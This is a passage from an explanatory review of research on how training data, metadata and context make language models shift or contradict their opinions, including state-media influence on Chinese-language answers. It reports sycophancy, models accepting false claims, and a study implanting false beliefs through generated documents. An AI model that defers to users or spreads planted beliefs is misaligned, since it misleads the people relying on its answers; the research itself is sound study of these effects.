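The addresses do not need to be meaningful to help the model in training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, average performance was the same. The labels may help mainly by showing which documents come from the same site. A model could then learn what those documents have in common, including how reliable they are, though the experiment did not measure reliability.

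Only some labels speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained without them on 100 billion, but that quality scores and broad labels for topic and format gave no speedup. Gao and colleagues found that short topic descriptions, such as "technology leader biography", helped almost as much as addresses. The amount of detail may explain the difference, since *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that models trained with more detailed labels represent a document's topic more accurately.

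Labels can also help a model keep both conflicting claims. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, so the correct answer depends on the country. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They tested the models on 1,700 questions, each with different correct answers for two countries. The questions did not mention a country, so the researchers supplied it separately in the prompt.

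With labels in pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the answers changed in the right direction for both countries on 24.1 percent of the questions, compared with 21.4 percent without labels. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 percent. The labels therefore helped, but even the better model failed on about three quarters of the questions.

A model is right to change its answer when a fact varies by country, but the same ability could make it reverse its opinions more often depending on context, because a newspaper's name in the prompt would become a stronger cue. None of these studies tested opinions, and the labelled models are still small. *The SMeL Test* describes earlier labelled models as proofs of concept without modern post-training.

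### What happens to the version that loses

A model that prefers one claim may still retain the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for traces of both claims inside four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model further on invented biographies, which for 1,000 people gave two conflicting versions of one detail, such as the university they attended. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same biographies without the conflicting versions.

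A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which next token it would predict at each one. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40. Then the copy trained on conflicting biographies became less certain, while the other kept becoming more certain. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers. The copy trained on conflicting biographies seems to have kept both conflicting claims available until the late layers.

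The researchers also replaced the activity in one layer of the conflicted copy with the corresponding activity from the copy that had seen only one version. Depending on the model, this changed the answer to that version in 21 to 67 percent of cases. For conflicts built from real facts, it did so in 14 to 43 percent. The transferred activity could have supplied the missing answer, so these changes are weaker evidence than the late rise in uncertainty that the conflicted copy had stored both versions.

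A much larger model can also hold an old claim and a new one that contradicts it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, a post-trained model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 generated documents supporting a single false claim. They repeated this for 24 claims. When the claim was plausible, the model often used it in other tasks and defended it when challenged.

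Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge were less stable. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law, it could identify the claim as false. The new documents had changed some answers without removing what the model had learned before.

### When a source is too small to learn from

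In all of these experiments, the model saw each claim often enough to learn it, but a rare claim may have almost no effect. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text in varying proportions and measured how often the model could complete a sentence about a person with exactly the right detail.

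With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when the biographies made up 25 percent of the text or less. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only when their share rose above about 30 percent. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters scored close to zero at a 30 percent share and about 80 percent at a 40 percent share.

Longer training did not solve the problem. With the ratio kept at 20 percent, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still close to zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The larger model also failed after seeing each biography about 200 times. If only the number of repetitions mattered, halving the ratio would double the training needed. That was roughly true at ratios above 40 percent, but below this the required training rose much faster.

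Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the limited amount of information a model can store. Training reduces the average loss most when the model uses that capacity where it improves predictions the most. As a made-up example, suppose one more unit of capacity would reduce the loss on biographies by 10 points or the loss on web text by 5. When biographies make up 20 percent of the text, using the unit for biographies reduces the average loss by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, while using it for web text reduces it by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. The model therefore reaches a lower loss by ignoring the biographies. At 40 percent, the reductions are 4 points for biographies and 3 for web text, so learning the biographies lowers the loss more.

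Training longer on the same mixture doesn't change this comparison, but using a larger model does. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so another unit of capacity might reduce the loss on web text by only 2 points. When biographies make up 20 percent of the mixture, that lowers the overall loss by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, less than the 2 points from learning biographies. The larger model therefore learns biographies that the smaller one doesn't.

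In the researchers' mathematical model, the threshold ratio is approximately proportional to

1 / (p · M^(α + 1))

Here p is how often each fact appears within the biographies, M is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. The formula predicted that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact would be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn a fact that appears about one fourteenth as often.

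There is some evidence for the same pattern in ordinary models. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects than smaller ones could. Gu and colleagues could not count how often each subject appeared in the training text, so they estimated it from page views.

The formula also suggests that a model can learn rare material without that material taking up a larger share of the corpus, if some of it is removed so that each remaining fact appears more often. Keeping only half of the 1.28 million biographies raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 37 percent. Accuracy stayed near zero when 62.5 percent were kept, because each biography still appeared too rarely.

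Shorter wording has a similar effect without removing anyone from the data. One test used real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and added brief entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping biographies at 10 percent of the training data. Adding entries equal to 10 percent of the original biographies' length increased the number of facts learned about fourfold, and adding 30 percent increased it about twentyfold.

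The exact thresholds probably do not apply to opinions. Knowing one invented person's birthday does not help a model predict anyone else's, so the model has to store each fact separately. But the claim that rent control discourages building appears in many documents, and learning it helps the model predict all of them. A model can therefore probably learn a common minority stance from far less than 30 percent of its corpus. Gu and colleagues also expect the threshold to be less sharp for a varied collection of text, because some facts in it are easier to learn than others.

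The detailed arguments for a minority view are more like the biographies. A tenants' group may support rent control because of a history of evictions that only a few local documents describe. A small model might learn that tenants' groups support rent control without learning this reason. It could then give the minority stance when the context suggests a tenants' forum, but defend it with generic arguments.

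If the minority stance were too rare to learn, the model would give the majority answer even when the context clearly suggested the minority source. The mixture formula would wrongly predict a reversal because it assumes perfect learning. A larger model trained on the same corpus might learn the minority stance and contradict itself, even though the smaller model had seemed consistent.

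## Opinions that shift with the user and the preceding text

A chatbot's answer to a question about rent control can change if the user first mentions that he rents out two flats, pastes in a landlords' newsletter, or spends an hour discussing something else. In some cases, the makeup of the pretraining data has little to do with the change.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Earlier text may change a model's answer because it resembles one source in the corpus more than others. The model then continues the text as that source would, as the mixture formula predicts. A model may also copy or favour whatever is in its context, regardless of who would write it. This is probably why a model gave the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere after a bank balance of $1,622 appeared in its context. Or the model may agree with views that the user states or seems to hold, a tendency researchers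 call sycophancy.

When a landlord gets an answer that landlords tend to like, imitation and deference are both possible reasons. Other cases could tell the explanations apart:

| Text before the question | If the model continues a source's voice | If it copies | If it defers to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says he is a landlord | Opposes the cap | Little change | Opposes the cap |
| The user pastes a landlords' newsletter without comment | Opposes the cap | Repeats the newsletter's wording and claims | Little change, unless it assumes the user agrees |
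| The user proposes capping rents on odd-numbered floors only | Little change, since hardly anyone writes this | Repeats the proposal | Supports the proposal |
| A paragraph about kitchen tables | No change | Mentions tables, but favours neither side | No change |

A model could do all three at once, so a single experiment rarely rules any of them out.

### Arguments for one side

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how arguments in the context change a model's stance. It used 107 American debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about 1,000 arguments written by people. Each question had neutral wording, so the user appeared to have no view. The model saw no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and four more answered questions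 on the ten issues that most divided the first five. Each model answered six versions of every question 15 times in each condition.

Some answers depended almost entirely on which arguments the model was given. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2 percent of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, when given only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut the negative verdicts to 6.7 percent.

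Many other answers were hard to change. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95 percent of the time before it was given any arguments. For each of the five models tested on every issue, even one-sided arguments made no difference on some issues. Arguments occasionally backfired, as when Llama 3.1 8B's answers became somewhat more favourable to a TikTok ban after it was given arguments against one.

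Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, ran a similar test on four models with the 62 Political Compass propositions. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each proposition. Kaur scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement) and averaged ten runs with different wordings. Mistral averaged −0.28 with no argument in the prompt, 0.79 with a supporting argument and −0.58 with an opposing one, so the supporting arguments turned mild disagreement into agreement.

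The effect was less regular than those figures imply. When the opposing argument came in the same message as the proposition, Llama 3.2's average rose from −0.31 to 0.07, towards agreement. It fell to −0.62 only when the argument came in a second message, after the model had answered. In both formats, answers to some propositions were hard to change, including those about the superiority of "our race" and penalising businesses that mislead the public, while answers about whether charity is better than social security changed easily.

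Kaur attributes the shifts to sycophancy, but her prompts introduced each text as an argument for or against the claim, not as the user's opinion. The models could instead have been copying the text, imitating people who make such arguments, or responding to the reasons given. Sycophancy is an even less likely explanation for Triedman and Shmatikov's results, because their questions were neutral.

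In their experiment, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3 percent of the time when asked directly. The researchers suspect it was deliberately trained to do so. It stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even an equal number for each side. A user who pastes in two opposing articles may therefore get an opinion that the model would otherwise withhold.

### Long reading and long conversation

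Geng and colleagues asked models for their positions, gave them a long task and then asked again. In one set of tasks, two models from different developers discussed moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, which the researchers chose because the models disagreed on them. Some discussions were debates, in which each model defended its own side for ten rounds. In others, one model tried to persuade the other with a set technique, such as presenting facts or telling stories that evoke empathy.

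GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of debates and in 72.7 percent of trials that used facts. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9 and 27.2 percent. The rates would probably be lower on a random set of questions, because two models are unlikely to disagree when the answer is obvious. Some of the changes were in decisions about whether to help with a request, which are not opinions in the usual sense.

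In the reading task, models summarised political books and documents of up to 80,000 words on 14 topics, half of which leaned conservative and half progressive. The models then chose sides on 51 survey issues, such as rent control. In a separate research task, they searched the web for material on the same 14 topics.

| Model | Changed position after reading | Changed position after research |
|---|---|---|
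| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

In the Grok 4 experiment, the 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy were only in the model's context, and its parameters stayed the same. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an article by Geng, describes the model as having been "trained on" the text, but gives the correct account further down. The 27.2 percent figure covers both progressive and conservative texts.

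After the models read a text, their stated positions moved towards its politics. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models started out mostly progressive and so had more positions to change. Research had less effect than reading, and Geng and colleagues point out that the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries of what it found.

The researchers also tested whether the models acted differently. In one scenario, the model worked at a border checkpoint and decided whether to admit a traveller without documents. Another model judged which political position the decision implied. GPT-OSS-120B changed its decisions in 15.6 percent of cases after reading, more than twice as often as it changed its stated positions. But a single decision can be weak evidence of a political view, since an official who turns the traveller away may just be following the rules.

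To find out whether arguments about a particular issue caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 percent of cases after reading the conservative texts, both in full and with 200 sentences hidden. This fits the idea that the model infers a type of speaker from a text's general character and applies that speaker's views to other issues. However, the ten most relevant sentences alone changed its position in 76.7 percent of cases, so long exposure was often unnecessary. Results with progressive texts were less regular.

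### Passages that have nothing to do with the question

Unrelated text makes a better test because it contains no argument that could reasonably change an opinion. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each Political Compass proposition. The articles covered six household objects, six kinds of music and six American presidents. For each paragraph, a model wrote 2,480 answers, across ten wordings of the question and four instructions that pressed it to take a side. The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to rarely refuse.

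The table gives average shifts on the test's economic and social scales. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarian answers.

| Wikipedia paragraph | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 5.25 | 3.01 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −0.57 |
| Gospel music | 0.58 | 1.46 |
| Jazz | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Table | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Sink | 0.68 | 0.97 |

For comparison, the test's makers placed Trump and Joe Biden about 1 point apart on the economic scale and 2 points apart on the social scale in 2020.

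The results for Trump, Obama and gospel music support the idea that the model adopts a voice. Some of the answers written after the Trump paragraph imitated his way of speaking. The effect of furniture is harder to explain, because people who write about tables have no shared politics. Unrelated text may make a model's usual answers less firm. If the model normally leans left, as most do on this test, its average would move right. But the jazz paragraph was just as unrelated and had almost no effect. Household objects also made little difference in the Mistral models that D'Avenia and Basile tested, so the table result may be peculiar to Llama.

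Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested directly for copying. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give a higher probability to words already in its context. Liu and Chu measured it for whole sentences in 26 models, using factual questions and 130 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. For example, before asking how important family is, they might show the model a statement about not wanting immigrants as neighbours.

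They calculated how much this raised the average log-probability of each token in the statement when scored as the model's answer. The increase was 3.91 for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 3.35 for one with 32 billion, so each token became about 50 and 28 times as probable on average. The opposite opinion on the same subject also became more probable, which is hard to explain if the model was only imitating someone who held the first opinion.

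Unrelated statements also changed the answers that models gave. Liu and Chu compared each model's answer with and without a statement before the question, and averaged the results over six models:

| Answer without a statement | Same side after an unrelated supporting statement | Same side after an unrelated opposing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | 82.1% | 73.4% |
| Opposes | 54.9% | 63.6% |

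The side taken by the unrelated statement made a difference of about 9 percentage points. Most of the instability did not depend on that side, since many answers changed even when the statement and the original answer were on the same side. Some of the instability may come from the scoring, which assigned each answer to a side by comparing its wording with two sample statements.

Liu and Chu traced the copying of factual statements to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off these heads, 2 to 4 percent of the total, reduced entrainment by nearly half, while switching off the same number at random had almost no effect. They did not repeat this test with opinions.

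As models grew, they copied the context less, but the context influenced other, related sentences more. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models rely more on the context's topic and style, and less on its exact words. If so, a larger model given a landlord's newsletter may repeat less of its text but still express its outlook.

### Agreement with the user

Evidence that a model defers to users has to show that its answers depend on the user's own view. Triedman and Shmatikov describe work by Sharma and colleagues in which models judged a piece of writing more or less favourably depending on the opinion expressed in the prompt. They also note that developers have withdrawn models for agreeing with users too much. Geng and colleagues cite a study in which what a model had inferred about a user's identity affected its recommendations. The model may have been deferring to the user, but it could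 also have been continuing the text in the voice of the user's social group.

How a user words a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) generated 65,778 false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 styles and checked whether each of 16 models accepted the claim or kept to the correct answer. Commands to remember the claim, formal wording and appeals to authority were unusually persuasive. Statements that attributed the claim to someone's brother or said only that it might be true were unusually unpersuasive.

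Simple copying would not produce these differences, because every version mentions the same city. Deference to the user would explain why the brother's opinion has a weak effect, since it isn't the user's own. The strong effect of formal wording and authority could instead be explained by the model having learned which kinds of sources are reliable. Neither explanation accounts for why the tone people use with small children is also persuasive.

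Post-training and greater size usually made models less willing to accept false claims, but the post-trained Qwen3-8B accepted them more often than its base model. These results provide little evidence about sycophancy on contested questions, because refusing to agree that London is in France is different from refusing to flatter a user's politics.

### What changes inside the model

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They showed it yes-or-no questions with both the correct and the incorrect answer, and trained a classifier to tell from its internal state which answers were factual. For each set of questions, they then calculated

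margin = Σ [φ(q, correct) − φ(q, incorrect)]

where φ is the classifier's score for an answer to question q. A positive margin means that the model represents the correct answers as more factual than the incorrect ones. They trained the classifier partly on examples in which the model had been told to answer with the opposite of the truth, so that it would not merely detect which answer the model was about to give.

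The researchers then placed finished conversations in the model's context, as though the model had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in another, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed positive for general science questions. Accuracy fell from 77.8 percent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general questions.

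In another conversation, two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious. The model's representation of the answers switched back and forth with the side it was playing. This is good evidence for the voice explanation. Copying should have produced a growing mixture of both sides, since everything said so far remained in the context, and deference should have moved the model towards its opponent.

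Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The model seems to adapt more to a role it has apparently been playing than to a subject it has only written about. But the stories and conversations were different texts, so differences other than the role may have contributed. The experiments covered few conversations and no political disputes, and they did not establish that the changed representations caused the changed answers. The smallest Gemma model tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change.

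### How much the corpus can explain

Of the three explanations, only imitation of a source depends directly on which people hold which views in the corpus. A mention of letting out flats can suggest opposition to rent control only if landlords in the training text tend to oppose it. A model would learn copying even if every writer held the same opinions, because documents repeat their own names and phrases. Deference could come from post-training or from the many conversations in the corpus in which people agree with each other, and neither would require one side of a dispute to be over-represented.

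The training corpus therefore plausibly explains why models shift towards the politics of a recognisable source, such as a conservative book or a president, but it does not explain well the effect of a paragraph about tables or why Claude stopped refusing. None of these studies compared the shifts with the training text, even for the political sources.

### Whether weakly represented positions are easier to overturn

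The mixture formula implies that a narrow majority should be easier to reverse than a large one. Suppose a model supports rent control 60 percent of the time and free school meals 95 percent of the time. A cue that quadruples the odds of opposition would lower support for rent control to 27 percent, but support for school meals only to 83 percent. Under greedy decoding, the model would switch to opposing rent control but continue to support school meals.

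*Do Words Reflect Beliefs?* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested how 12 models responded to 19 economic statements and then to arguments for and against them. Left-leaning models kept their original stance in 58 to 95 percent of cases, and right-leaning models in 68 to 89 percent. How firmly a model held a stance varied by topic and did not always follow its general political leaning.

These studies don't show whether the amount of training text makes the difference, because none of them counted the text on each side. Post-training could also make an answer resistant to change, and Kaur thinks it did so for some of the most rigid ones. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's response to conflicting facts was related to how prominent the subject was in the pretraining data, but the same may not hold for opinions. A direct test would be to train several models on corpora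 that differ in how much of the text expresses a given view, then show them all the same counterargument.

### When changing an answer is reasonable

It is often good for a model to change its answer after hearing a good argument. John Stuart Mill's defence of listening to opposing views inspired Triedman and Shmatikov, who take no position on how open-minded a model should be. A model that rejected a report of Argentina's World Cup victory because its training data ended earlier would be less useful. People who give a model documents usually want it to consider those documents when it answers.

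That defence works only if the quality of the argument causes the change. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with whichever side of the statues debate it had just read, although a careful reader would allow for having read only one side. The arguments were also standard ones that had probably appeared many times in its training data. Kaur reports that stronger arguments have more influence but gives no figures. The defence also doesn't cover a paragraph about a sink, which contains no argument.

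A high open-mindedness score on Triedman and Shmatikov's benchmark isn't evidence of good judgement either, because the scoring gives the most weight to reversals that the balance of arguments least justifies. When arguments reverse a model's most common answer on an issue, the score for that issue rises by the size of the shift multiplied by a weight. The weight is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one majority and 3 for equal numbers on both sides.

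AIhub raises the question of which positions should change with context and which should stay fixed, but does not answer it. New evidence about local housing would be a good reason to give the landlord a different answer, and the chatbot could tell him what had changed its assessment. If the only new information is that he owns two flats, the chatbot has more detail about his interests but no new evidence on whether rent control would benefit the city.

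## Answers that change with the language of the question

Asking a model the same question in two languages is one of the clearest ways to test whether its contradictions come from its pretraining data. Translating the question adds no arguments or user opinions to the context, so the model has less to copy or agree with. But it changes which documents the question resembles, which may be why GPT-4o-mini switched sides in the Aegean dispute when asked in Turkish instead of Greek.

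Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *State media control influences large language models*. They argue that governments controlling their own media also influence models built abroad, because text from those media ends up in the training data. Five of their six studies concern China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

### How a prompt's language selects text

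A text's language is one of the strongest cues to its source. English-language newspapers almost never contain a question in Chinese followed by an answer in Chinese. A model that had learned its corpus perfectly would therefore give those newspapers almost no weight in the mixture formula when answering in Chinese, even if they supplied most of the text on the subject.

Suppose a corpus's text about China's political system is 90 percent English and 10 percent Chinese, and that 30 percent of the English text and 80 percent of the Chinese text is favourable. Overall, 35 percent of the text is favourable, but a model that perfectly matched the text in each language would answer favourably 30 percent of the time in English and 80 percent in Chinese. A government that wrote much of the Chinese text could therefore largely determine the answers in Chinese while barely affecting the overall balance.

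Real models apply some of what they learn in one language when answering in another. If the model in this example drew equally on both languages when answering in Chinese, 55 percent of those answers would be favourable.

How much training in one language affects answers in another depends partly on whether the languages share tokens. Chinese characters and English words are represented by different tokens, so training that makes one Chinese phrase more likely to follow another may have little effect on the equivalent English phrases. Qi and colleagues, cited by Waight and colleagues, found that models answer factual questions more consistently across two languages if the languages share more vocabulary. Waight and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained mostly on English use it internally as an intermediate step when working in other languages, so the separation between languages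 is only partial.

### State-coordinated text in a Chinese corpus

The first study measured how much Chinese training text repeats what the researchers call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripts or selects. They used two collections of this media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

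They searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million Chinese documents. To compare two documents, they split each into overlapping five-word sequences and calculated the cosine similarity. If no sequence repeats within a document, this is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

For example, if an article has 100 sequences, a web page has 400, and they share 40, the pair scores 40/√(100 × 400), or 0.2. The researchers counted any score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

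About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total. The share was similar among documents that mentioned football or the weather, but it ranged from 3 to 24 percent among those that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions. The state's text is therefore concentrated where it could most affect answers about politics. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

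Most matching pages repeat only parts of a state-coordinated article, often alongside unrelated material. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia in a typical training set, but that figure compares pages from anywhere on the web that reuse state text with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for reused Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. Developers may also add Wikipedia separately or repeat it, which would lower the ratio further.

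In other ways, the study underestimates the state's influence. The two collections contain only part of what the government scripts, and counting documents cannot show what censors removed or what people decided not to write.

### Phrases that models complete from memory

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models' output. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' continuations with the real endings.

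They counted a phrase as memorised if the normalised edit distance was below 0.4. This distance is roughly the fraction of characters that need inserting, deleting or replacing to turn the model's ending into the real one. By this standard, the models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. Halving the threshold to 0.2 roughly halved the rate for state phrases.

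Official language is formulaic, so a model might guess some endings without having seen them. To check this, the researchers looked up how each opening continued in about 9.5 million web documents. Only 6 percent of the state openings always continued the same way, compared with 44 percent of the others. The state phrases should therefore have been harder to guess, which makes it likely that the models had seen them in training. The test doesn't show how much state text the training data contained or whether it affected the models' opinions.

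### Adding three kinds of Chinese text

In the third study, an experiment, the researchers continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, each on a different collection of Chinese text. Llama 2 13B is an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its original pretraining data. The first collection was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. The third was a random sample of CulturaX pages of similar length, with state-coordinated text removed.

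The researchers then trained every copy on the same set of mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. They asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a copy trained on the instructions but no extra Chinese text.

After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The table summarises answers to two of the questions, translated from Chinese, after 64,000 examples of each kind of text.

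| Text added | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, voting is free and there is a multi-party system |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
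| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The clearest contrast is in the answers about autocracy, where the model with no added text and the one with added scripted news contradict each other, although they may also mean different things by "democracy". The scripted-news model's answer refers to "people's democracy", a term the Chinese state uses for its own system. On local elections, even adding ordinary web pages produced a more favourable answer than adding no text.

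The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. It is also a poor guide to the effect on a commercial model. All the text added to this copy was scripted news, and it was added near the end of training, when new material tends to have the most influence. A commercial model's training data would mix such text with far more Chinese writing of other kinds. The differences between the three collections are stronger evidence, because each copy received the same amount of extra training. The main conclusions were the same with Llama 3.1 8B.

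Outside simplified Chinese, in which the training text was written, the scripted news had the strongest effect in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean. Traditional Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. Vietnamese was less affected, perhaps because it writes its many Chinese loanwords in the Latin alphabet. This pattern suggests that shared tokens matter, but they may not be the whole explanation, because traditional and simplified Chinese are also two ways of writing the same language.

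### The same questions to commercial models

In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated each answer into the other language so they could show both answers in Chinese or both in English without revealing which one had been translated. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and chose the one in each pair that reflected better on the leader, institution or country in question.

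When the question was about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance, but most assistants preferred the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English answer on others.

In a larger version of the study, language models judged answers to 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, they chose the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 68.8 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company showed the larger difference. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Chinese state media often defends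 other authoritarian governments, which could explain the results for Russia and North Korea.

These percentages can include pairs in which both answers criticise a leader, one more gently than the other, so they don't measure how often the answers contradict each other. The study doesn't report how many pairs took opposite sides.

The fifth study repeated the test with questions from real users, in case the researchers' own questions had been unusual. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

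The researchers estimate that only 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. About half of those prompts asked the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 30 percent asked for information or an opinion. Someone who requests an essay may not realise that the language of the request could affect how the essay portrays the government.

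### Media freedom in 37 countries

If control of the media causes the difference in Chinese, similar differences should appear in other languages. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live. This excludes languages such as Spanish, in which one government's media is mixed with text from many other countries. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

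In countries with less media freedom, answers in the national language were more likely to be more favourable than those in English. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages differed little, or the English ones were slightly more favourable. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced English with Spanish and when they used other measures of media freedom. With Chinese, it held for three of the four models. Questions about leaders produced much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions, especially in the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

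The ten countries in the two lowest categories of media freedom, which include Vietnam, India, Türkiye and Kazakhstan, are all at least partly in Asia. The six in the highest category are all Nordic or Baltic. The two groups therefore differ in many other ways that could help explain the correlation, such as wealth and how people usually write about those in power.

The researchers partly addressed this by asking the models about the United States and China in the same languages. If writers in less free countries were simply more polite about all governments, the same pattern should have appeared. It generally did not, although the models were somewhat more favourable towards China in the languages of less free countries. A shortage of training text is also unlikely to explain the pattern, because Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers too, but their countries have relatively free media.

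### Results from newer models

The researchers ran the original audits between November 2023 and February 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. When the paper came out in May 2026, the researchers published new tests on a companion website.

*Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable towards China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable only 59 percent of the time, because its English answers were already very favourable. In English, for example, it described China's legal system as fundamentally fair.

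*Cross-Model Audit* compares the models with each other in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. A comparison between languages would miss this kind of slant, because a model with the same strong slant in each language can give consistent answers.

The difference between countries also persisted. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much more favourably newer models answered in its national language. This calculation appears to include China along with the original 37 countries.

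The new tests excluded any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original tests kept refusals. This exclusion matters most for models that refuse often. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. If DeepSeek mostly refused the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers could be misleading.

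Newer models also completed many more state-media phrases from memory, but part of the increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the researchers let newer models write up to 256 tokens per completion, instead of 64, and searched the whole completion for the best match, so there were more chances of finding one. They also instructed the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it. The results show that newer models still reproduce state-media phrases, but are weaker evidence of how much the rate has risen.

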